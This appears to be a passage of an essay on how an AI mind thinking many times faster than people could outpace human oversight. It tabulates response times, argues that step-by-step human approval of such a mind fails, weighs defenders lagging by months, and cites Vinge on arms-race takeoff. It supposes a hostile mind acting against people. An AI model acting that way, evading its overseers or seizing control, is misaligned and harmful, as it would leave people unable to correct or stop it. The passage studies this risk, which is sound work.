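The centre said attackers were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. So the attackers' advantage lay mostly in reaching weak systems before their owners fixed them. Lower costs also mattered because they let more people attack more targets at once.

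The lead that a mind thinking N times faster than people could gain is their response time multiplied by N. The response times here are round figures.

| Human response | Thinking time at N = 10 | At N = 1,000 | At N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-second trading halt | 50 seconds | 83 minutes | 58 days |
| An hour for an engineer to find a fault | 10 hours | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| A day to call an emergency government meeting | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
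| Two weeks to install a security update everywhere | 20 weeks | 38 years | 38,000 years |

At N = 10, people could still deal with a hostile mind much as they deal with opponents who have had longer to prepare. At N = 1,000, a mind could spend years thinking about what a committee might decide before the committee met. Nobody could supervise such a mind by approving each step, so safeguards would have to act automatically, like the trading halt, or be in place beforehand, like the security updates that would have stopped most of the autumn's attacks.

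The table doesn't show that a fast mind would cause a catastrophe. A mind that wanted to do harm would still need access to something dangerous, and much of what it did in the physical world would happen at ordinary speed. Even thirty-eight years of thought wouldn't help it once its computer was switched off. The danger is greatest where the mind can act as fast as it thinks, as in computer networks and electronic markets, and where people can't undo the damage. The release of a pathogen, for example, can't be reversed the way exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash.

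Defenders could use fast minds too, and gradual progress helps most here. Suppose speed rises 13-fold a year and the leading mind reaches N = 1,000. A defender one month behind would have a mind at about N = 800, which could follow most of what the leader was doing. A defender a year behind would have one at N = 77. If the leader had instead jumped from human speed to N = 1,000, even a defender one month behind might have nothing faster than a person.

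Expecting a sudden change could also be dangerous. Vinge considered a very fast takeoff during an arms race one of the few developments that could be truly deadly. He imagined two states spying on each other, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good. Eventually the race would come down to its final hours, "where very big chances are taken". Governments that believed they were in such a race might take those chances even if the takeoff was years away.
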